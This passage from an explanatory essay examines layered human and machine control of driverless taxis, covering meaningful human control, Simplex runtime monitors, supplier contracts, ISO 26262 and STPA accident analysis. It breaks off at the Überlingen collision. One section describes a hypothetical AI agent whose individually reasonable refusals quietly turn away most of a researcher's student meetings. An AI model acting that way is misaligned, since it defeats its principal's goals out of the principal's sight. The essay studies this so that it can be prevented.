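| Engineers update the software | Weeks to months | Almost none once installed | A type of situation | The whole fleet |
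| A regulator bans a company from freeways | Hours to days | The company and its software | A type of road | The company's cars in that state |
| A legislature changes traffic law | Years | Regulators, companies, software or drivers | All driving of a certain kind | Every car in the state |

Physical distance does not appear in the table because it matters only if it causes delay. The remote agent in Michigan was over a thousand miles from the school bus in Austin, but the agent's answer concerned that one bus and affected the car almost at once. The agent's reason for giving that answer was therefore close to the car's behaviour on the proximity scale. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio consider a more extreme case, in which someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater and the vehicle responds about 14 minutes later. They still count the intention as proximal because only the relative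 order of reasons matters, and a fixed delay does not change that order.

This works if every reason has the same delay. But suppose the Mars vehicle also has software that avoids craters. Engineers decided years ago that it should, yet their decision takes effect as soon as a crater comes into view, long before anyone on Earth could respond. So "time" can mean how old a reason is or how quickly it takes effect in a new situation, and for software these are very different. For safety, the speed of response usually matters more.

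A software update is distal in one sense, since engineers write it long before the car meets a particular bus. But once installed, it can control the car as directly and specifically as a driver braking. Defenders of the scale can reasonably reply that it ranks reasons, not people. An engineer may have a distal reason, such as making safe cars, and a much more proximal one, such as having the car stay still while a stop arm is out. Calvert's levels miss this distinction because they give each party only one place.

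The scale does not measure how many vehicles an error can affect. A remote agent's wrong answer can send one taxi past a bus, while a wrong line in an update could send thousands. Anyone deciding how carefully to check a change should probably give the number of vehicles affected at least as much weight as proximity.

### When layers disagree

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that whether a car responds more to its driver or to people further away depends on its design. Designers therefore have to decide what happens when the two conflict. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a passenger who wants to be home in time for a football match. The passenger would not mind if the car went slightly over the speed limit or ignored a stop sign that drivers often overlook, but the law forbids both.

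Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a simple procedure for such cases:

1. Set aside any reason that clashes with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that remain, follow the most proximal.

The car would then keep to the speed limit and stop at the sign, but follow the passenger's wishes on anything the law does not decide.

They illustrate the procedure with two drivers on a foggy night. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and steers by hand. She does not see a wrecked car in her lane, so her car takes over and swerves round it. Her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her own plan to get home safely. John comes to the same wreck on autopilot and knows he ought to help, but does not want to. When his car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, stops, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

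Lucy's car overrode her for the sake of something she wanted, whereas John's overrode him for the sake of strangers. The procedure treats the two cases alike, but many people who would welcome a car like Lucy's would refuse to buy one like John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not necessarily recommending cars like John's, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track.

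Applied literally, the procedure also gives odd results when one person's reasons conflict. A passenger on her way to work suddenly wants to stop for coffee. This would make her late, and her plan to be on time is more distal, so the car drives on. But people are entitled to change their plans. A more distal reason may also be a bad one, such as an outdated rule that nobody has repealed. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the procedure only as an example and accept that other policies could give users more freedom.

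*Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) applies a later version to a zebra crossing. It ranks four groups from lowest to highest: pedestrians, then drivers and passengers, then vehicle designers, then the road authority. The system responds to the lowest group whose reasons are compatible with those of all the groups above. If a pedestrian is crossing lawfully, the car stops, even if its driver would rather not. If a pedestrian stands in the road just to hold up traffic, priority passes to the driver, who may honk or steer carefully around, but the law still protects the pedestrian from being hit.

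Pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to the car's behaviour. Mecacci and colleagues give pedestrians priority because they are more vulnerable and suffer more from a lack of control. They state openly that this is a normative decision that no measure of proximity reflects.

They would also allow some speeding, in the name of freedom, where the risk to safety is lower. This is hard to reconcile with their ranking, since the speed limit comes from the top of it. It also resembles a practice they criticise elsewhere, in which designers take over the legislature's job by programming cars to break traffic rules. The proposal would be more consistent if the road authority decided how much speeding to tolerate.

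### What people want and what they have reason to do

Some failures come from mistakes rather than conflicting aims. The remote agent in the Austin case was wrong about the bus, but presumably did not want to break Texas law.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes motivating reasons from normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, typically a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can also be right about the facts but wrong about what those facts give them reason to do. Both kinds of mistake can occur anywhere on the proximity scale. A driver may wrongly believe that steering right leads to her exit, or that an early night will help her career.

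Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful human control should track normative reasons. The tracking condition draws its appeal from theories of when people are responsible for their actions. These theories imply that a drug addict with irresistible cravings lacks control. She acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it, but she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. Veluwenkamp concludes that if responsiveness to good reasons is what gives a person control, it should also be the test for a machine. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, however, describe the scale in terms of intentions, plans and goals, which may not correspond to any good reason.

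This seems right about the school bus, since the car should have responded to the extended stop arms and not to the agent's belief about them. It is less clearly right when the person is making a bad choice about their own life. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a car to drive to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. The car surely may refuse, though, if someone tells it to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge.

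Veluwenkamp could reply that people's right to choose their own destination is itself a normative reason, but then somebody has to decide how far that right extends. Kozlovski discusses a proposal for a "moral operational design domain", which would set moral limits in advance, as an ordinary one does for roads and weather. It might forbid driving on lawns except in emergencies and tell the car not to evaluate destinations. This is practical, and it openly leaves the judgement to whoever writes the limits.

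Veluwenkamp also raises a problem for his own view. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. Drivers and designers would then have the same reasons, so knowing that a car tracked good reasons would not be enough to tell who was responsible for it. Veluwenkamp sees three ways out: reject such theories; return to motivating reasons and find another justification for the tracking condition; or let the tracing condition alone settle who is responsible, which is the option he prefers. The proximity scale would then still be useful for design, but not for identifying who is responsible, which is one of the purposes its inventors gave it.

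In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend the idea that reasons can be tied to particular people by appealing to their roles. A university researcher must protect confidential work because she belongs to an institution with rules about it, and must make time for students because she supervises them. These duties are hers even if the underlying moral reasons apply to everyone. They accept that the theory then covers only cases where someone has such a role. Engineers, remote agents and regulators have fairly definite roles, so the reply may also work for a taxi fleet.

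### When the reasons do not settle it

Kozlovski argues that even a system that knows all the good reasons and makes no mistakes may have no best option. He takes an example from Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the matter, and for most people it would not. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

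Kozlovski's military example concerns soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Their commander can negotiate or punish, and must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd for a program to give each consideration a number and calculate an answer, because several responses are defensible and no amount of information or computing power would show that one was best.

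He directs the same criticism at the proximity scale. Giving each reason a "proximity value" seems to require a common unit, and for many reasons no such unit may exist. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have a partial answer, because they say that proximity is not an absolute value and that only relative position matters. One can place a law further from the car's behaviour than a wish to turn left without measuring either. (The 2023 work does call proximity a "unit of measurement", so the misunderstanding is not entirely Kozlovski's fault.)

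Ranking reasons by their proximity to the technology does not rank them by importance. It also doesn't help when two reasons are equally close, for example when the same passenger wants both a fast ride and a smooth one. The car must still act, so whoever chose its default setting will have made the decision.

Kozlovski describes two general ways of choosing in such cases. One is to adopt a more precise definition of what counts as better, even if the choice of definition is arbitrary. The other, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is for a person to commit to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. Kozlovski leaves open how either would work in an AI system. Chang's approach seems to require a human, which is a reason for designers to ask users or public authorities about such trade-offs in advance.

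Accountability suffers if the people using a system do not know which trade-offs its designers built in. Kozlovski gives the example of a program that recommends one patient over another for an organ transplant when either choice would be reasonable. A doctor who says that the program considered the patient's age has not explained why the other patient, who also had good claims, should go without. To answer for the decision, the doctor would need to know how the designers had weighed those claims. Some theorists would have the program make no recommendation in such cases, but it would be of little use if they are common.

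### Right at each step, wrong overall

A system can also follow all its immediate instructions and still defeat their purpose. In the words of Baum and colleagues, "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails." Their main example is an AI agent, a program that pursues goals by taking many steps on its own. It handles a research-group leader's correspondence, dealing with dozens of messages an hour and declining meetings when it has a good reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The researcher cares a great deal about mentoring and would object to this pattern, but could not detect it from any single refusal.

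Mecacci and Santoni de Sio interpret a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 in a similar way. The car was on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise. It would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his proximal intentions. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not act on that intention. A car able to do so might have slowed gradually and stopped in the emergency lane after he had ignored several warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control. This holds only if the added automation serves the driver's plans.

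As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose writing distal reasons down before the agent starts. The person in charge draws up a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should consider and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. She later examines patterns across many of the agent's actions and revises the agenda. This review would bring the neglected students to her attention. It would also reveal cases that the agenda did not settle, so that she could decide what she wanted or at least recognise that she was unsure. The proposal is a useful reply to Kozlovski because it lets people discover and deal with underdetermination over time, without assuming that anyone can eliminate it by calculation beforehand.

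The proposal is a philosophical argument with a hypothetical example, not a tested method. Its analysis of responsibility covers only cases where one person is in charge of one or more agents. A taxi fleet answers to a company, several regulators and the public, who would not all write the same agenda.

Another practical question is whether a machine can recognise reasons at all. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that the relevant system includes people, roads and rules, so the car need not understand everything itself. For cases where software does make the decision, *CARE Drive* (2026) presents a method for checking whether a driving model's decisions change in a systematic and understandable way when it is given explicit human reasons. Such a test could show that a car responds to both the passenger's hurry and the speed limit, but people would still have to decide which should prevail.

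## How do components inside the machine check one another?

A rule about stopping for school buses affects a driverless taxi only if the taxi's software turns the rule into braking. Engineers usually divide this software into three parts. Perception software turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a bus 30 metres ahead with its stop arm out. Planning software chooses what to do, and execution software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Many designs add a runtime monitor, which can override the other three.

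### Goals pass down, reports pass up

Planning is itself divided into levels, much like Michon's levels of driving. A route planner sets goals for a manoeuvre planner, which sets goals for a motion controller. Reports pass back up the levels and become more general as they rise. The motion controller needs the exact speed of each wheel, whereas the route planner needs only a report that the road ahead is closed.

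4D/RCS, a control architecture devised for military command structures, organises control in levels from high command down to a vehicle's motors. Its basic unit is a node, which can be a person, a machine or a mixture of the two. According to *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022), a node interprets sensor data, updates a model of the world, predicts the consequences of possible actions and ranks them. It then acts by setting goals for the nodes below. If it finds no safe action, it puts its part of the system into a fail-safe mode and informs other nodes.

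Each node reports to only one superior and has an "authorised power", the range of actions it may take without referring to that superior. This is meant to let an inquiry trace every action to an identifiable person. However, a node can refer a problem upwards only if it detects one, and the superior may be wrong, as the remote agent in Austin was. A monitor outside this chain of command could in principle have kept the taxi where it was.

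### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. Lui Sha described the general idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

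Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates this with sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but simple enough for engineers to prove correct. Suppose they also have a much faster program that is too complex to verify. They can let it rearrange the list, but not add, change or delete items, and then quickly check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted even if the fast program is full of errors.

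A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command would take the machine. This requires a complex controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor. They repeat the following steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, *u*.
2. The monitor predicts the state *x*′ that the machine would reach from its present state *x* if it carried out *u*.
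3. The monitor checks whether *x*′ lies in the recoverable set *R*. This set contains the states from which the simple controller can bring the machine back to normal operation, or to a stop, without breaking a safety limit on the way.
4. If *x*′ is in *R*, the machine carries out *u*. If not, the simple controller takes over.

In symbols, with *f* standing for the prediction:

command = *u*(complex) if *f*(*x*, *u*(complex)) ∈ *R*, otherwise *u*(simple)

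If the machine starts inside *R*, every command that passes the check keeps it there, so the simple controller always takes over from a state it can handle. This holds whatever mistakes the complex controller makes, provided that the prediction is accurate and the simple parts work. Sha adds that the simple parts must run on time and that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt them.

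The simple controller does not have to do everything the complex one does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. A car's backup controller might only be able to stop the car. The Boeing 777 has a more capable backup, which uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years, while the normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for the 777. Sha says the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the backup can handle.

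### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, and its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, so the car needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres. The recoverable set contains every combination of speed and distance that leaves the car enough room to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car covers 1.5 metres between checks.

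At 25 metres from the lorry, the planner proposes keeping the same speed. This would leave 23.5 metres at the next check, so the monitor allows it. At 23.5 metres, the planner proposes the same again. This would leave only 22 metres, so the simple controller brakes at once and the car stops a metre short of the lorry. A monitor that looked only at the present state would have intervened at 22 metres, which is half a metre too late.

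Real brakes also take time to respond. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 3 metres before it starts to slow, and needs 25.5 metres in total to stop. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 31 metres. If the monitor's calculation leaves out the delay or the wet road, the car will hit the lorry even though every component has followed the rule.

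Designers leave a margin so that the backup controller takes over before the machine reaches the true safety limit. In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) surround the complex controller's permitted region with a buffer zone that allows for delays in computing, communication, sensing and the motors.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. If it returned control as soon as the machine re-entered the recoverable set, control might keep switching between the two controllers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, deal with this in an experiment on balancing a pendulum upright. They combine the pendulum's angles and speeds into one number, *x*ᵀ*Px*, where *P* is a matrix of weights. The simple controller takes over when this number reaches 1 and keeps control until it falls to 0.1.

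### Learned controllers on real machines

Simplex is attractive for neural networks because nobody has to verify the network itself. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested it on a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its planned path. A neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban test track. The monitor could switch to either of two simple controllers.

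In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path. The simple controllers took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. These figures exclude takeovers at the start and end of the route, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to breaks in the path data. The monitor's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, in a 50-millisecond control cycle.

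In earlier tests by Jäger and colleagues, the physical robot had to predict further ahead than the simulated one to stay within its limit. They ran 4,000 simulations in which they reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the simulated robot within the limit every time. But the simulation used the same equations as the safety proof, which left out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. When they injected faults into the physical robot, looking one step ahead let it stray by as much as 11.4 metres. Looking ten steps ahead still allowed three violations, all in tests that used both simple controllers. Looking fifteen steps ahead prevented all violations.

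For the neural network, Jäger and colleagues chose twelve steps, a setting they had not used in the fault tests. The three successful runs are encouraging, but the safety margin came from trial and error, and the proof does not cover it. The researchers suggest including the missing physical effects in the proof, which would be a better basis for a guarantee.

To protect the monitor from the software it checks, Nesti and colleagues ran the monitor and a neural network in isolated parts of one computer. The network drove a small rover along a corridor, but only the monitor's part of the computer could operate the motors. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course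 without a collision.

### Contracts between suppliers

A car's camera, brakes and planning software may come from different companies, none of which tests the whole car. Engineers can use assume-guarantee contracts to specify how such components fit together. A contract is a pair (*A*, *G*), where *A* is a set of assumptions about the component's surroundings and *G* is what the component guarantees if they hold. If an assumption fails, the component can do anything without breaking its contract. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) compares a contract to a datasheet, which specifies performance only under stated conditions.

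One component's assumptions often include another's guarantees, as *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (2024) notes. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) works through an example with a vehicle and a supervisor that sets its speed. The vehicle guarantees to keep within a margin *ε* of the commanded speed *u*. To keep a safe distance *dₛ* from an obstacle at distance *d*, the supervisor must therefore obey

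*u* ≤ (*d* − *dₛ*)/Δ*t* − *ε*

where Δ*t* is the length of a time step. Suppose the obstacle is 20 metres away, the safe distance is 5 metres, the step is one second and the vehicle is accurate to 0.5 metres per second. The supervisor may then command at most 14.5 metres per second, because the vehicle might actually travel at 15.

Now suppose that a camera supplier guarantees position reports no more than 0.3 seconds old, while the supplier of the braking monitor assumes that they are no more than 0.1 seconds old. Each component passes its own tests. But at 15 metres per second, the lorry in the braking example could be 3 metres closer than the monitor's calculation allows for. Even though that calculation includes the brake delay, the monitor would act too late, and the car would hit the lorry at about 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h). Both suppliers have kept their contracts, so neither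 has a fault to repair. The hazard comes from the mismatch between the guarantee and the assumption, and only someone who compares the two suppliers' documents will find it.

The company that assembles the car is in the best position to do this, and software can help. An operation called the "quotient" uses the contract for the whole system and the contracts for the parts already chosen to calculate what a missing part would have to guarantee. This works only for conditions that somebody has written down, so the age of the reports could not be checked if the braking supplier never stated a limit.

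Similar gaps can occur between safety standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a car's electronics, while ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed a car that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in traffic jams. Werling and colleagues found that the standards overlap in some places and leave potential "responsibility gaps" in others.

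### Splitting a safety requirement

ISO 26262 gives hazards a safety level from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The level determines how rigorously engineers must design and test the components involved. A requirement normally inherits the level of the hazard it addresses.

This can be impractical if a component is very complex. The standard therefore allows "decomposition", which replaces one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels. For example, two separate components might each be able to stop the car. Engineers can split a level D requirement into two at level B, or into one at C and one at A (Mohan, 2018, *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*).

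Sari and Reuss (2019), in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, give two conditions for splitting a safety requirement between components. Each new requirement must be enough to achieve the safety goal without the other, and the components must be sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both requirements keep the original safety level. If two braking components shared a power supply, for example, a single fault could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The car would then have two less rigorously developed components and no real backup.

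Decomposition is meant for systematic faults, such as design errors, and does not relax the targets for random hardware failures. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, says that some companies have applied the method in ways that do not fully match its intent.

It is also difficult to apply to perception. In a simplified version of BMW's design, a "comfort channel" normally drives the car. Three other channels, using radar, a camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), each check whether the car is keeping a safe distance. If the comfort channel does not respond enough and at least two of the three request emergency braking, the car brakes. The two-of-three rule keeps a single false detection from triggering an emergency stop, or a single missed one from preventing it. The three channels are trained on separate sets of data, which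 makes them less likely to fail together.

Despite this redundancy, each channel had to keep the original safety level. The standard allows a lower level only if each channel can meet the original requirement by itself, and no sensor can detect every obstacle with certainty. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard. The rule adds work, but it is a reasonable precaution while engineers cannot be sure that an unusual object won't confuse several sensors at once. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of the standard that covers decomposition, is due for revision.

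### What a monitor can miss

A monitor checks only what somebody has specified. The delivery robot's monitor measured its distance from the planned path, so it would not have reacted to a person standing on that path. In an example from Werling and colleagues, if nobody has specified that a car should adapt its speed to bad road surfaces, an analysis under ISO 26262 will not count driving fast over potholes as a malfunction and will not lead to a safety mechanism for it. A monitor that checks only for collisions would not have flagged the Austin taxi for passing a school bus with plenty of room.

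*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing monitors focus on matters such as collisions and road boundaries. They do not usually check whether a command still lets the vehicle complete its journey, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget, so a series of safe manoeuvres could leave a car stranded.

A monitor may also rely on the same sensors as the software it checks. In the rover experiment, the monitor did not use the camera because lidar measures distance more reliably. But the neural network used the same lidar readings to steer, so a lidar fault could have affected both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy, which duplicates components, remains vulnerable to design faults and to faults that affect several copies together. It recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, and applies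 Simplex to perception as well as to control.

Finally, a monitor can intervene when nothing is wrong. During one of the delivery robot's tests, its navigation software recalculated the route, and the jump in the path's curvature made the monitor take over briefly and unnecessarily. This was harmless, but a car that brakes hard for an imaginary obstacle may be hit from behind. Wider safety margins prevent more of the accidents a monitor is designed to prevent, but they also cause more false alarms. Nesti and colleagues made the rover's safety zones narrower at the sides because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have stopped the rover repeatedly.

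### Operating limits and safe stops

The operational design domain is like an assumption in a contract for the whole car. The maker promises that the car will drive safely as long as it stays within the domain's limits. People set those limits, but the car's components must detect when it is about to cross them. Werling and colleagues give the example of a system that drives in traffic jams on German motorways at up to 60 km/h. It asks the driver to take over when it rains or the jam clears, and before the car reaches roadworks or leaves the motorway.

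*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) criticises the standard's tacit assumption that a vehicle is safe once a faulty function has shut down. That may be true of a lane-keeping aid with an attentive driver, but the driver of an automated car may not respond, so the car must keep steering and braking until it has stopped. The system in Werling and colleagues' example waits a set time for the driver to respond, then makes a controlled stop in its lane. It does the same if a fault prevents it from continuing safely.

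Engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition", a state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not complete its trip. Stopping is not always safe. A stationary car is probably less dangerous in a slow traffic jam than in a fast motorway lane or on a level crossing. The components needed for the stop must also work when conditions are unsuitable for normal driving. If heavy rain blocks the camera's view, for example, the car needs another way to find a safe place to stop.

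A driverless taxi has no driver who can help, so a safe stop usually gives remote staff time to do so. Designers must then decide what is allowed to restart the car. After an emergency stop, the rover's neural network could not resume control until a human operator acknowledged the stop. This rule prevents the software from resuming control by itself, but it makes the machine depend on the operator's judgement.

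## How do the layers control and inform one another?

A person who remotely restarts a stopped taxi relies on the car's cameras and on the company's rules and training. The company relies on its cars and staff to find out what happened. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, and Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), both treat such arrangements as a problem of control. Instructions pass down through the layers and information comes back up, and an accident can start with a fault in either the instructions or the information.

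### Rasmussen's levels

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, arranges the parties that manage an industrial hazard in six levels, from top to bottom: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Each level turns the instructions it receives into more specific ones for the level below. A law leads to a regulation, then a company policy, then a work plan, and finally a physical action such as opening a valve. Information travels back up through work logs, incident reports, safety reviews and public opinion.

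People almost never follow the resulting rules to the letter, because the people who wrote them could not foresee every local difficulty. Civil servants can even stage a kind of strike by obeying every rule. After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule, even if that person only did what everyone else did.

The levels also change at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, then management, then law. Rasmussen reports that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. One response was to give employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards and let them work out how. This moves detailed decisions to people who know the work, but it also makes regulators more dependent on what companies tell them, and Rasmussen notes that a control system can perform no better than its measuring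 channel.

### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen describes everyday work as movement within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers look for cheaper ways of working and staff look for easier ones, which tends to move the work towards the safety limit. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while they continue.

Backup safeguards can hide this drift. If one safeguard lapses, nothing visible happens because the others still hold, so nobody has an obvious reason to restore it. One person's margin for error then depends on what people in other departments have already done.

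Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Managers had transferred the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made some sense locally, and none of the people involved could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen concludes that if an extra precaution had prevented the final error in such a case, another error would very likely have caused the accident later.

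That conclusion is hard to test. Rasmussen supports it with court reports on disasters such as Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl, but these leave out companies that cut costs in the same way and had no disaster. The reports therefore show that drift can end in catastrophe, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The account still suggests that a taxi company could drift towards unsafe operation by gradually giving each remote agent more cars. As long as most answers were right, nothing on the road would reveal that the agents had less time to think. Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins alone would help, because people tend to use them up; he cites radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He would rather make the limits visible to the people working near them and let them practise coping there.

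### STAMP: every layer as a controller

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), each layer is a controller. A controller has a goal, which for safety means keeping something within limits. It sends commands down to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the results. It also has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. According to *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018), this picture includes the current state, the ways that state can change and how the relevant quantities ought to relate to one another.

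The scheme applies to both software and institutions. A car's planning software controls the car's movement using a process model built from sensor readings. A regulator controls a company through rules and orders, using a process model that comes largely from the company's reports. If its process model is wrong, either controller can give a command that makes sense according to the model but doesn't fit the actual situation.

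The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the Mars Polar Lander to illustrate how a system can fail without any component breaking. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines on landing, and it relied on very sensitive sensors in the legs to detect touchdown. Unfolding the legs was expected to produce false signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors and software had worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would have missed the problem.

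People make similar mistakes when feedback is missing. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the software so that pilots can tell when they have stopped, although stronger pedals would also have lasted.

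### Analysing one command in a taxi fleet

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this model to look for accidents before they happen. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. Identify commands that could be unsafe.
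4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Take a remote agent's permission for a stopped taxi to proceed, such as the answer in Austin. The loss to prevent is an injury, and one hazard is a taxi moving where people may be crossing. The control structure includes the company, the agent, the car's software and the car. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous, and each applies here:

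| Kind of unsafe command | Example in the taxi fleet |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires | A taxi has stopped on a level crossing, and no agent gives it permission to leave |
| Somebody gives an unsafe command | An agent lets a taxi pass a school bus that has its stop arms out |
| The command comes too early or too late | An agent judges the scene correctly, but a child steps into the road before the taxi moves |
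| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | A taxi passes one bus with permission, then treats the same permission as covering a second bus |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes. An agent who lets a taxi pass a loading bus probably has a wrong process model, perhaps because the video is unclear or the question is ambiguous. The car's own process model may still be right, in which case a designer could require the car to wait until a second agent has looked. If the problem is an outdated permission, the designer could instead have the permission expire after a second or two and make the car check the road again before it moves.

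Safety measures can conflict. Waiting for a second agent is sensible when a vehicle is behind a school bus, but could be fatal when it is on a level crossing. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can reveal the conflict, but the designers still have to decide which situations justify waiting. The same analysis applies one layer up, to the company's commands. For example, a manager whose only feedback is a monthly average of waiting times may order more agents on to a shift too late.

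### Which layer can act in time

Even a correct command cannot prevent a crash if it arrives too late. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres for each second before braking begins. It then needs another 19.3 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the rate used in the earlier lorry example.

Suppose a car needs 19.3 metres to brake and an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead. The car must start braking within 20.7 metres, which it covers in about 1.5 seconds. Any layer that takes longer than this to detect the obstacle, decide and send a command cannot prevent the collision by braking. A runtime monitor that responds in a tenth of a second stops the car with about 19 metres to spare. If a remote agent needs three seconds, an assumed rather than measured figure, the car would travel 42 metres in that time and hit the obstacle before it started to brake.

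A faster connection would not solve this. Even from Waymo's centres abroad, where the signal takes 250 milliseconds each way, the connection accounts for only half a second of the three seconds, or about 7 metres of travel.

For the outer layers, the relevant distance is the total driven by the whole fleet. The table assumes a response time for each layer and a fleet total of four million miles a week, which is what Waymo's cars were driving in February 2026.

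| Layer | Assumed response | Distance covered meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | 0.1 seconds | 1.4 metres by one car |
| Remote agent | 3 seconds | 42 metres by one car |
| Regulator restricting the fleet | 1 day | About 570,000 miles by the fleet |
| Engineers updating the software | 2 weeks | 8 million miles by the fleet |
| Legislature changing the law | 1 year | Over 200 million miles by the fleet |

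Slower layers can still prevent a crash by acting beforehand, for instance by setting a lower speed limit near schools. At 30 km/h, the car in the example would have about four seconds to spare instead of 1.5, so even the remote agent would have just enough time to stop it.

Even when a taxi has already stopped, the street keeps changing while an agent thinks. In three seconds, a child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers just over 4 metres, easily enough to get from the kerb into the taxi's path. An answer that was right for the image the agent saw may therefore be wrong by the time the taxi receives it.

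### Überlingen: two commands at once

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic control centre in Zurich was controlling both planes. Each also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft. When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other gets a command to descend.

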